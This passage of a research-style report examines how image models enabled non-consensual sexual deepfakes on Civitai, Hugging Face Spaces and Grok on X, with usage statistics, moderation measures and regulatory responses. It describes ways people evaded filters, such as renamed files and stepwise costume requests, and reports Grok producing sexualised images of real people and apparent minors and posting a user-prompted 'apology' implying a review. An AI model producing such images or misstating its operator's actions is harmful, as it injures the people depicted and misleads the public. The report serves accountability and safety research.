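| Of these, deepfake models | 1,085 (35%) | 186 (14.5%) |
| Of these, sexual models | 164 (5.3%) | 44 (3.4%) |
| Downloads of the Flux deepfake models | 721,705 since release | 75,632 in a month |

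The percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers examined only LoRAs on Civitai but every kind of customised model on Hugging Face, including complete models, which seldom depict a single person. For Stable Diffusion, the gap would remain after any plausible correction. Even if only one in ten of the Hugging Face models was a LoRA and all 11 deepfake models were among them, deepfakes would make up 2.8 per cent of those LoRAs, a quarter of Civitai's share.

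For Flux, the gap between the platforms may disappear when only LoRAs are compared. Hugging Face had more than 3,000 Flux variants at the time, and almost 1,000 of them were tagged as LoRAs. If a third of the 1,286 models in the sample were LoRAs, including all 186 deepfake models, deepfakes would make up 43 per cent of the LoRAs, more than Civitai's 35 per cent. This is a rough guess based on incomplete tags, but it makes the Flux gap doubtful. Civitai's download total covers at most about five months, so it averages at least 140,000 a month, roughly twice the Hugging Face figure.

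Hugging Face's written rule was stricter. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause in its content policy against "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", and they found no mention of consent in the description of any deepfake model they examined. The clause can't explain why the share of deepfake models was about 50 times higher for Flux than for Stable Diffusion, because it applied equally to both. The researchers thought Hugging Face mostly waited for complaints. Later in 2025 the technology news site 404 Media read Hugging Face's policy and found nothing that explicitly forbade models of real people, so uploaders may not have known about the rule.

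The difference in audience probably explains more. Hugging Face hosts over a million models for all kinds of tasks, and most of its users aren't looking for models of film stars. Civitai was built for images, with searchable tags, galleries, tips and, as Wagner and Cetinic report, a "celebrity-creator leaderboard". The two sites had similar shares of sexual models, so Hugging Face's respectability alone doesn't explain the difference between them. People who made models of real women had an obvious reason to publish them on Civitai while the site allowed them.

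### What the rules covered

Until May 2025, Civitai's policy held that "everyone has the right to their own likeness" and prohibited showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context". As Hawkins and colleagues point out, this policy applied to the images on the site. It did not forbid models that could generate images of a real person, as long as their sample images were not mature or suggestive.

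That left a large gap, because a user can attach two LoRAs to the same model. One uploader could publish an actress's likeness with clothed samples, and another could publish a sexual pose with samples of an invented woman. A moderator who checked each page would find nothing wrong with either. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* describes people combining files like this to make NCII. An add-on whose name refers to undressing had 363,060 downloads, making it one of the 30 most downloaded in Wagner and Cetinic's collection.

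After an investigation by 404 Media, Civitai's built-in generator began refusing prompts that paired celebrities' names with sexual terms, according to *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The site's members, moderators and models stayed the same. The filter did not apply to people who had downloaded the models.

During the same episode, one member complained that explicit content had "made Civitai unique" and that the site was now like any other. Another estimated that it made up 90 per cent of the site's content, while the chief executive, Justin Maier, had argued that less than 20 per cent was rated PG-13 or above. Wagner and Cetinic's count of more than 40 million pictures better supports the member's estimate. The share that Civitai itself graded as explicit rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024.

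Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors far better, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model designed to make them. Civitai had also signed up to child-safety principles drawn up by the charity Thorn. In a progress report, it said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing between five and ten models a month. Civitai applied this rule to the model files, before anybody could download them, and the law on such material is severe. No technical obstacle had prevented Civitai from treating LoRAs of adult women in the same way.

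Civitai's record on minors was imperfect, though. Wagner and Cetinic extracted the captions used to train many of the site's most downloaded models. About 5.6 per cent of those models had captions with terms that usually refer to sexualised drawings of children. Many of the terms came from automatic captioning tools based on an anime site, so uploaders may not have chosen them. The models that Hawkins and colleagues looked for and did not find were photorealistic.

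### Paying for a likeness

In late 2023 Civitai launched "bounties", which let members offer a reward for a picture or model they could not make themselves. They paid in Buzz, the site's currency, which cost $1 per 1,000. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found that at least one early request was for a private person with no significant presence online. Bounties extended the risk of deepfakes to people whose abusers had a few photographs but lacked the skill or equipment to train a model.

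In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected the 4,847 requests still publicly listed from roughly the first 14 months. They sorted most of them with GPT-4.1, a language model, and checked by hand every request it marked as a deepfake. They confirmed 323 requests for deepfakes, about 7 per cent of the total. Of these, 289 were for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men, and actresses were the largest group. Requesters had chosen a winner for 84 per cent of all requests, and the average reward was between $5 and $6.

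Only 24 of the 323 were openly explicit. The other 299 had "safe" sample pictures and wording, but that is weak evidence of how the buyer meant to use the result. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* reports that 86 per cent of the deepfake requests involved LoRAs. A buyer who gets a LoRA instead of a picture can keep making pictures of the same person in private.

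Civitai put a notice on some of the requests for real people, reminding members that only decent, non-commercial pictures were allowed and telling the person depicted how to ask for removal. It appeared on 85.6 per cent of the "safe" deepfake requests but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones, where it mattered most. With so few explicit requests, the rate for that group is uncertain.

In one case, members tried to moderate the community themselves by publicly questioning the ethics of a request. The man who had posted it replied that the sample pictures showed his wife. Nobody on the site could check whether that was true or whether she had agreed.

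In August 2024 Civitai banned requests for models of real people. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued, and old ones were still on the site in early 2026. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in the month of the ban. Paid requests were never the main source of these models. The study found 323 paid requests in more than a year, while by the end of that period uploaders were publishing over 2,000 such models a month, mostly without a commission. Some members arranged payment privately in the comments, so the true number of commissions is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change that conclusion.

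### The payment companies step in

The companies that handled Civitai's card payments brought about the change that members and moderators had not. On 23 April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme pornography, stopped members from earning money with content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This did not satisfy the processor, and from 23 May members could no longer use credit cards to buy Buzz or start a membership, as *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

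On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove all models and pictures of real people, including harmless ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) extended the ban to fan art of film characters such as Indiana Jones, because they have an actor's face. The company called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, signed in the United States that week. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish NCII, including AI-generated pictures, and requires platforms to remove it on request. Civitai hoped to bring likeness models back eventually, with a way to verify consent.

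The ban closed the gap in the old policy by applying to models as well as pictures, so moderators no longer had to guess what somebody would do with a file. It was also crude, because Civitai had to remove a LoRA of Vladimir Putin made for satire along with the thousands of LoRAs of actresses.

Payment companies can put pressure only on sites that need their services, not on volunteers who store files for free. Many Civitai members took their models to a rival, Tensor.Art, but in July that site also restricted celebrity models, again because of payment processors (404 Media, 2025).

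### Where the models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their work before it deleted anything, which also gave other people time to copy the files. Members had begun to organise on Discord earlier in May, when the payment companies' demands became known, and some shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced what happened to models deleted from Civitai, with help from Wagner and Cetinic, who had a list of them. Civitai had removed at least 50,000 models of real people, and more than 5,000 of them had reappeared on Hugging Face. The copies had bland names such as "Test model", so a search for an actress would not find them. People found them through a separate archive site by entering the model's old name or address, or the file's hash, a string of characters calculated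 from its contents.

By these figures, about a tenth of the models had moved. The true share is higher, because the count covers only one destination, a couple of months after the ban, and excludes private copies. Deletion also didn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. It probably mattered most to newcomers, who lost a place to browse models with pictures, ratings and advice.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the copies. Later in 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* still easily found such files, including some targeting teenage celebrities, and judged that they broke the site's rule against sexual content made without consent. Most of the files appeared to come from the Civitai archive. This casts a little doubt on how well Civitai had kept out models of young people, although the teenagers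 may have been 18 or 19. In 2026 Transformer found similar tools aimed at senior American politicians, including a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet. By then Britain had passed a law against distributing such tools, but it was not yet in force.

The copies might not have been hard for the company to find, because a hash identifies an identical file whatever its name, and the archive's users were already searching by hash. The copies also came from few accounts. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, followed links from the archive to 3,820 model files on Hugging Face and found that 424 accounts had uploaded them. These files included every kind of harmful model, not only likenesses. About 80 per cent of the repositories holding them had an empty description or none, which is a crude warning sign but easy to check.

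Hugging Face had few Stable Diffusion deepfake models while Civitai welcomed them, but it gained thousands within weeks of Civitai's ban in 2025. Its low share in 2024 was evidently due in good part to Civitai being more convenient, which helps answer the earlier question about rules and audience.

### How much activity survived

No study has counted deepfakes made with Civitai's models before and after the ban, so we can only infer its effect from other measures. Wang and colleagues come closest to a full count of the models that remained. They searched eight repositories, including Civitai and the archive, for models whose descriptions advertised harmful uses, and had found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. Only 935 of these were for generating likenesses of real people.

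The 935 models that Wang and colleagues found are far fewer than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai alone, but most of the difference could come from the method. Wang and colleagues searched for about ten keywords in each category of harm, which would miss a LoRA labelled only with an actress's name or one called "Test model". The low count does suggest that few people now advertise deepfake models openly. Still, sixteen of the models targeted particular social-media creators, with training pictures taken from the women's own accounts.

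The study also found that 79 per cent of the harmful models added to the archive in April arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai changed its rules. So many arrivals in one day look more like a single automated import than thousands of separate decisions to leave. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, which suggests that people were backing up models but had not yet left the site.

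*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined the sexual models that users shared on 4chan and found that 98.7 per cent of the links led to a single archive of removed models. The original hosts had deleted 63 per cent of those models at least once, but all of them could still be downloaded. These figures don't measure how many deleted models survive, because people don't post links to files that have vanished. Nearly 60 per cent of the models shared were LoRAs of particular people. The paper recommends that sites focus on stopping harmful models before they are published, and the record of Civitai's rule on minors supports that advice.

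*It Takes a Forum* (2026) looked for displacement more directly. Sharing of models and related resources on 4chan rose in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban, and then fell back. The paper calls this possible displacement, which seems right because the rise was short and could have had several causes. In September, members were still asking one another where to find LoRAs. One replied that a well-regarded maker shared his only by torrent, which passes files directly between users, "because he is American". He was still making them, but the new law or the fear of it had led him to use a method that fewer people know how to use.

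The ban had a real benefit, though no one has measured it. It stopped about 2,400 new celebrity models a month from appearing on a site with 12 million visitors, and no equally large replacement is known. 404 Media, which had campaigned against the site for years, expected the ban to hamper the makers of NCII significantly, "at least temporarily". The ban did much less about the models that people had already copied, and it came two and a half years after the first of them.

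### Communities that want deepfakes

Another closure in the same month provides better evidence about the images themselves. MrDeepFakes, a website dedicated to sexual deepfakes, opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its forum for them. It shut down on 5 May 2025, when a company it depended on withdrew its service. By one count, the site had 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the closure and the Take It Down Act, they combined other pornographic sections of each forum so that the combination tracked the deepfake section before the end of April. They then measured how far the deepfake section departed from it.

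Activity rose on all three. One forum averaged 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than estimated. A second gained 103 posts a week in its section for AI-generated pornography, and 4chan's board for adult requests gained about 3,300. Of 1,000 opening posts the researchers read on that board, 86 per cent were requests for sexual fakes of real people. MrDeepFakes had averaged about 130 posts a week over its lifetime, so the rise looks too large to come from its former members alone, though what counts as a "post" differs between sites.

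The timing is less clear than the totals. On the first forum, the rise began in March, before either event, perhaps because British rules on illegal content were coming into force. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, and there were so few other boards to compare it with that even the strongest possible result would have had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. Civitai's ban also fell within the period, and the study can't separate its effect from the rest. But posting on these forums rose, and if the loss of Civitai had sharply cut the number of deepfakes, the drop would probably have been noticeable there.

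These forums were moderated too. The one that gained 737 posts a week allowed deepfakes only of people who were at least 18 and met one of several criteria for fame. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro trusted it more than the others as a measure of deepfakes because they considered its rules so clear. In most sections, a post had to include pictures, videos or links to them, which kept out idle chat and maintained the supply of material. Members also encouraged one another. In *It Takes a Forum*, 89.7 per cent of the reactions to a newly shared LoRA on 4chan were positive.

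Such rules can protect some people. On 4chan's request board, which had minimal moderation, most of the targets were private individuals, and the men who posted their photographs often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. The forum that required targets to be famous kept fakes of women like these out of its deepfake section, but its moderators still allowed fakes of actresses.

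## Hugging Face's hosted image editors in 2026

Hugging Face came to host thousands of the models of real people that Civitai deleted in 2025. Users normally have to download such models and run them themselves. But Hugging Face also lets people edit pictures in a web browser, using small apps called Spaces that run open-weight models on a server. Because Spaces run on a server, they could screen requests as ChatGPT does. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, reported that very few Spaces had such screening.

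### Who can refuse a request

A developer makes a Space by writing a program, connecting it to a model and publishing it as a web page. A visitor to an image-editing Space uploads a photograph, types the change they want and gets a new picture back. Visitors pay nothing and install nothing, because the program runs on computers that Hugging Face provides. Hugging Face had 1.5 million Spaces by July 2026, according to Bouchaud and Semenzin's study for AI Forensics, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026).

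The developer of a Space can add a check on the prompt, the uploaded photograph or the finished picture. The few Spaces that check pictures typically use the classifier that Stability AI shipped with Stable Diffusion. If it flags a picture, the Space replaces the picture with a message suggesting that the visitor try another idea. Visitors can't switch the classifier off the way people running Stable Diffusion at home could, because only the developer can change the code on the server.

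Hugging Face controls the machines and can remove a Space altogether. Whoever trained the model plays no part in these requests.

### Nine models and one plain request

On 25 June 2026 the researchers identified the models behind the top Spaces in Hugging Face's "Image Editing" category, which the site sorts by "relevance". They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, to avoid harming a real person, and a six-word request for a topless version. Seven of the top nine models produced one.

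Press reports described these as the nine most popular or most used tools on the site, but relevance is Hugging Face's own ranking and may not match how much each tool is used. The researchers say they tested the models behind the Spaces, so the result concerns what the models can do. A Space with its own filter could still block a picture that its model can draw. Bouchaud and Semenzin do not explain whether the other two models refused the request or could not draw nudity.

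A sample of nine is small, but the researchers did not disguise what they wanted. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. According to WIRED, the Hugging Face models were mostly advertised as general image editors rather than undressing tools.

### What the programs check

The researchers also looked for checks on the pictures in the programs built around the models, since such checks make a capable model less dangerous. They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task, and used a language model, GLM-5.2, to review the source code of those that produced images or video. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress (2026), Senator Margaret Wood Hassan puts the number of Spaces reviewed at nearly 500. Only 3 per cent, or about 15, showed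 evidence of checking the finished picture, and none checked prompts or uploads.

The 3 per cent figure covers only well-liked Spaces, not all 1.5 million, and counts only filters that developers had written into the Spaces' code. Some Spaces pass requests to an outside service, which might apply its own filter. The researchers acknowledge that the language model may also have misread some of the programs. But even if it missed as many filters as it found, 94 per cent of the Spaces had none. Some of those Spaces may still be unable to produce a fake nude because of the models they use.

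### A week of requests

Outsiders had collected millions of prompts from Stable Diffusion's and Midjourney's public channels, but no such collection existed for Spaces. To see what people asked for, the researchers published image-editing Spaces as decoys. These recorded each request but generated no image and showed the visitor only a generic error message. The decoys did not advertise sexual use, and a notice told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to.

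In one week the decoys received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The researchers sorted them with Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that interprets images and text, partly to avoid looking at them all. They checked a subset by hand.

The table shows the denominator for each of the study's main percentages. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Finding | Share of what | Approximate number |
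|---|---|---|
| 3% checked finished pictures | Well-liked Spaces that produce images or video | 15 of nearly 500 |
| 73% were sexual | Submissions to the decoys | 789 of 1,081 |
| 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person pictured | Sexual submissions | 655 of 789 |
| 95% of the people targeted were women | Submissions seeking to undress or sexualise someone | 622 of 655 |
| 6.7% targeted a minor | Sexual submissions | 53 of 789 |

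The researchers observed only their own Hugging Face spaces, but some readers took the 73 per cent to describe Hugging Face as a whole. MLex's *Hugging Face lacks moderation of non-consensual AI sexual content, report finds* (2026), for example, attributed it to requests made "in the biggest Hugging Face spaces".

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the figure a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual content would presumably attract more sexual requests. That seems right for those Spaces, but well-known general editors could easily receive a lower share of sexual requests than the decoys did. Someone who wants to remove a background has little reason to try an unknown editor when a familiar one will do, while someone whom other services have refused has a reason to try every new one.

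The error message may also have raised the share. If people who wanted a nude reworded their request and tried again more often than people who wanted to restore an old photograph, their attempts would be over-represented. The researchers removed duplicates, but a reworded request may not have counted as one. They also chose not to log accounts or internet addresses, which protected visitors' privacy but left no way to tell how many people sent the 1,081 submissions.

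About 61 per cent of all submissions were attempts to undress or sexualise a person in an uploaded picture. The share that would have produced non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is probably lower, because some of the people pictured may have been AI-generated and a few may have consented. The researchers could not tell how many of the people were real.

Recognisably famous people accounted for only 3.6 per cent of requests, whereas the most popular likeness models on Civitai were mostly of celebrities. The technology probably explains much of this difference. Training a LoRA is more worthwhile for an actress whom thousands of people want to see, while an image editor works immediately on a photograph of anyone.

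The decoys also demonstrated what a Space's developer can do. The researchers recorded every request and refused them all.

### Free computing for an open model

Many people lack the hardware or skill to run these models at home, and a free Space requires neither. An open-weight model hosted without screening can therefore be easier to misuse than the same model offered only as a download. Closing every Space would still not stop people who run the models at home.

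This complicates the claim that hosted generators produce fewer deepfakes. A hosted service can refuse requests, but Hugging Face left that decision to developers. Most of the developers whose code AI Forensics examined added no check, so visitors could use a convenient hosted service with few restrictions.

The study can't establish how many fakes screening would have prevented, because the researchers had no comparable group of screened Spaces and some of the visitors would have gone to a commercial undressing service instead. But a nudity filter would probably have had little effect on other visitors. About 290 submissions to the decoys were for ordinary edits, such as removing a background, and a competent filter would have let nearly all of them through. It would, however, have blocked erotic pictures made with everyone's consent, which Bouchaud and Semenzin don't object to.

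### Hugging Face's rules and its reply

Hugging Face bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. These rules are easiest to enforce against material published on the site, such as a sexual sample picture on a model page. The page for a general image editor may contain nothing that breaks them. The violation occurs when a visitor uses the editor to make banned content, and other members may never see the result.

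The site's community could help enforce its rules. Members can like and discuss Spaces, and eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, links to instructions for reporting violations. One user warned on the company's forum, in *Urgent Community Concern*, that people could use Spaces to make explicit pictures from innocent people's photographs, and appealed to the moderators and other members. But AI Forensics found members using the site to compare undressing services by price and how well they preserved the victim's face. Some pages promoting such services disappeared after WIRED contacted Hugging Face, though the magazine could not tell whether its questions were the reason.

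Hugging Face did not answer those questions at first. According to Hassan's letter, the company later acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. In the same reply, it said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Bouchaud had told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily" do both.

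A universal filter may be as hard to build as Hugging Face says, because developers write their own programs and the filter would have to find the prompt and the picture in each one. The company could still require a check in every Space that edits photographs of people, or test those Spaces itself and remove the ones that fail.

A 5 August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that tests whether an app can generate NCII. The researchers ran it on Hugging Face's Spaces, and it automatically found some that could. Hugging Face could run such tests with artificial pictures, without reading anything that visitors submit. It would have to repeat the tests, because a developer could pass and then remove the filter, but repeating them would be much less work than scanning every request.

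Hugging Face already removes some of what it hosts. During Joe Biden's presidency it took down several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that in one case a co-founder cited a rule against impersonation without consent, and that similar models of Biden were still available. In July 2025 Hugging Face removed only some of the sexual likeness models that Transformer had sent it links to. When Transformer checked again in June 2026, most of the users it had identified still appeared to have accounts, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

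Removing models and Spaces in response to user reports works poorly for image editors. Someone can easily report a model named after an actress by sending a link to it. But a woman who discovers a fake nude of herself seldom knows which tool made it, and other people may be using the same Space to restore family photographs.

### Referrals in France and questions from Congress

After learning of the findings, Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission, Pharos and Arcom, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. Pharos is the French police service that takes reports of illegal online content, and Arcom is the French regulator of broadcasting and online platforms. How Arcom and the Commission divide their work depends partly on a platform's size. The Commission directly supervises platforms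 with more than 45 million users in the European Union, according to Bada (2026), in *Bruxelles s'apprête à classer ChatGPT et Roblox parmi les plateformes à risque*.

Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July. She asked what review a Space went through before the public could use it, and whether the company had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs. She also asked how many Spaces it had identified as capable of making NCII and how many it had removed. She requested answers by 20 August. Hugging Face is far better placed than outside researchers to supply those numbers, because it can inspect private Spaces and its own record of removals.

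On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make NCII or lack reasonable safeguards against making it. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December, subject to formal adoption by the Council of the EU. The safeguards requirement matters most here, because a ban limited to purpose-built undressing tools would not cover a general editor that undresses people on request.

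Bouchaud and Semenzin say the ban targets companies that develop such systems and users who create the pictures. That leaves Hugging Face's position uncertain. One company may have trained the model, an unrelated developer may have written the Space, and Hugging Face supplies the server. If none of them adds a filter, the authorities will have to decide which of them was required to.

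## Grok on X: public output without effective screening

People used Hugging Face's image editors privately in a browser, but on the social network X they made the same kind of request in public. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account there. Anyone could reply to another person's photograph, mention that account and ask for a change. Grok then posted the altered picture in the same thread, below the request and the requester's user name.

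xAI ran the model on its own servers and also owned X, so one company controlled the generator, the accounts and the place where the pictures appeared. It could have refused any request. The arrangement was also a hard test of Holz's claim that people behave better when their names appear on their pictures.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* explains that Grok removed most of the work of making a sexual fake. Previously, a user had to find a tool, upload a photograph of the victim, generate the picture in private and then post it elsewhere. On X, the photograph was often there already, and generating the fake also published it. The user had no chance to reconsider in private, and no moderator reviewed the picture before the victim's followers could see it.

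### From May 2025 to the national blocks

404 Media reported in May 2025 that X users were publicly using Grok to remove women's clothes in images. In August, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that allowed adult content, including full nudity. In December, xAI gave Grok new image-editing abilities on X, and requests to undress people multiplied through the month.

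On 28 December Grok posted a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16 years old. Grok then posted an "apology" stating that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had prompted the apology and that xAI itself stayed silent for days. The apology was therefore not evidence that xAI had begun a review.

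On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, compared the nine days starting that day with the nine days before. Grok posted 311,762 images in the earlier period and more than 4.4 million in the later one, about 14 times as many.

French ministers reported the pictures to prosecutors on 2 January. India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content, punish the users responsible and review how it governed Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia the day after. On 14 January X announced that nobody could use the account any longer to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The Philippines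 blocked Grok anyway on 16 January.

The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks within two weeks, after the company promised or introduced safeguards, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February. The three governments had some leverage because xAI hosted the model.

### Four counts

Several groups measured Grok's output during the surge. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 images that Grok had generated for about 8,500 users and used a Google model to describe each one. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed a full day of Grok's posts, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used an AI tool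 to sort a random sample of 20,000 images.

| Who counted | Days sampled | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| Oh | 5 to 6 January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
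| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | Realistic images of anyone in a sexual pose or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or 3 million in 11 days |

The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different people. Women made up 81 per cent of the minimally dressed people in Bouchaud's sample, so roughly 43 per cent of all the images showed a minimally dressed woman. Conger and colleagues found a similar figure, 41 per cent, using different software and slightly later images. The Center's figure is higher because it also includes men and children and is based on a broad definition.

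Unlike Bouchaud, the Center estimated totals, multiplying the shares in its sample by the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center counted 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, which gave an estimated total of 3,002,712, and 101 sexualised images of likely children, which gave 23,338.

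Those totals are less precise than they look. With a random sample of 20,000, sampling error could shift the 65 per cent figure by less than one point either way, or about 30,000 images. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The software's mistakes could change the totals more, particularly when it judges whether someone is 17 or 19.

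Bouchaud reported that 2 per cent of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but many were not sexual. He checked them by hand and found 30, or 0.15 per cent of the sample, that showed girls or very young women in minimal attire. The Center's rate was more than three times as high, but that doesn't show that the problem tripled, because the two samples overlap by only a few days and the definitions differ.

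Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 pictures a day, roughly a third of Grok's average daily output at the time. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gave 6,700 as a daily total, but that would make sexualised pictures only about 1 per cent of the output, and no other count supports a share that low. Oh also found that the five other leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 new ones an hour. Grok's rate was about 85 times their combined rate if 79 is the total for all five, or 17 times if it is the average for each site. The comparison covers only publicly visible pictures, so it leaves out those that users of undressing services made and kept private.

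No group counted deepfakes specifically. The Center did not look at prompts (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*), so its total includes invented people and people who, like Musk, wanted pictures of themselves in bikinis. But even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million pictures of women showed a real person who had not consented, users would have made 180,000 sexual deepfakes in nine days. MrDeepFakes, a forum that closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

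### Payment and filters

Grok's pictures on X stayed public throughout January. Users could see one another's requests both at the peak and after requests had fallen, so visibility alone can't explain the fall. Onlookers may have become more disapproving as the outcry grew, but by then X was also charging for the feature and had apparently begun to filter it.

The charge probably explains much of the fall in volume. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22 per cent of Grok's images before the change and almost all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept generating images at the same rate, the total would have dropped by 78 per cent. Conger and colleagues confirm a significant drop but give no figure. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". That was fair in the first days, but a charge keeps out people who won't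 pay, even if the motive for it is bad.

A charge less readily explains the change in what the pictures showed. About half had shown people in minimal attire, but by 13 and 14 January fewer than 10 per cent did. AI Forensics inferred that X had added safeguards, which would mean they were working before X announced them on the evening of the 14th. Subscribers may also have made fewer such pictures all along, which AI Forensics could have checked by comparing subscribers with non-subscribers in its December sample. If subscribers kept making as many images as before, and the sexualised share fell to a fifth of its earlier level, the total number of sexualised images fell by about 95 per cent. That is a rough guess, but a much smaller fall would be hard to reconcile with either finding.

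Conger and colleagues found gaps in the filter later in January, when Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other tight or revealing clothes. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, a study from Delft, covers public conversations from 19 February to 27 March, after X had supposedly fixed the problem. In 50,041 of them, Grok had made a picture that the researchers could still retrieve. A language model flagged 2,643 of these conversations as containing sexualised pictures of real people made at a user's request, and a researcher who read all the flagged conversations confirmed 1,526.

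The 3 per cent mentioned earlier comes from the Delft study. It can't be compared with Bouchaud's 53 per cent to show a fall, because Bouchaud counted anyone in a bikini, whereas the Delft researchers required an explicit request to sexualise a real person. The study has no data from before January, and it left out requests that produced no picture, so it doesn't measure how often the filter worked. It does show that the practice continued, with no sign of dying out. The daily rate was usually in the low single digits and once rose above 6 per cent.

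Only 5.2 per cent of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear, which X had singled out in its announcement. Users more often asked for other costumes or a series of small alterations. A filter that judges each request alone can miss a series in which no single step looks sexual. The researchers recommend that X check the original photograph, the conversation and the finished picture together before posting anything.

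By June the filters seem to have improved. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that a WIRED investigation still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's own site. But researchers told WIRED that filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that such pictures had become noticeably rarer on X. Users of Reddit and deepfake forums were also complaining about the stricter moderation, which is fairly good evidence because they wanted the pictures and had no reason to make xAI look good.

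### The app, where output was private

People could also use Grok through its own website and app, where nobody else saw the results unless the user shared them. On 7 January AI Forensics and WIRED reported that the image and video tool there, Grok Imagine, produced far more explicit material than Grok was posting on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics then analysed 2,000 conversations and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The conversations included deepfakes of politicians and pictures of people who might have been minors. AI Forensics passed the pictures of possible minors to the French authorities.

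This seems to support Holz, since people apparently went further when nobody was watching. But xAI had also set looser rules for the app, where it had been advertising Spicy Mode since August, so users may have made more explicit pictures there because the app allowed them. AI Forensics also doesn't present the 2,000 conversations as a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for private use.

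X's January restrictions did not extend to the app. After X announced them, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. Grok's public account had stopped producing sexualised images in bulk, but the chatbot still made them in private, even after the reporters warned that the person shown had not consented or would be humiliated. In March xAI limited image generation on the website and app to subscribers.

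Some of the people whom X had stopped in January may have moved to the app. Outsiders could count the pictures on X but not the people who moved. The measured fall therefore covers only public deepfakes, and the total number made with Grok probably fell by less.

### Imitation

Other users could learn from Grok's public replies how to make the same thing. They could see the wording of the request, the resulting picture, and that the requester still had an account. Midjourney's users had improved their pictures by copying one another in this way. Users on X had little to learn, because Grok granted short, plain requests and nobody needed to get around a filter.

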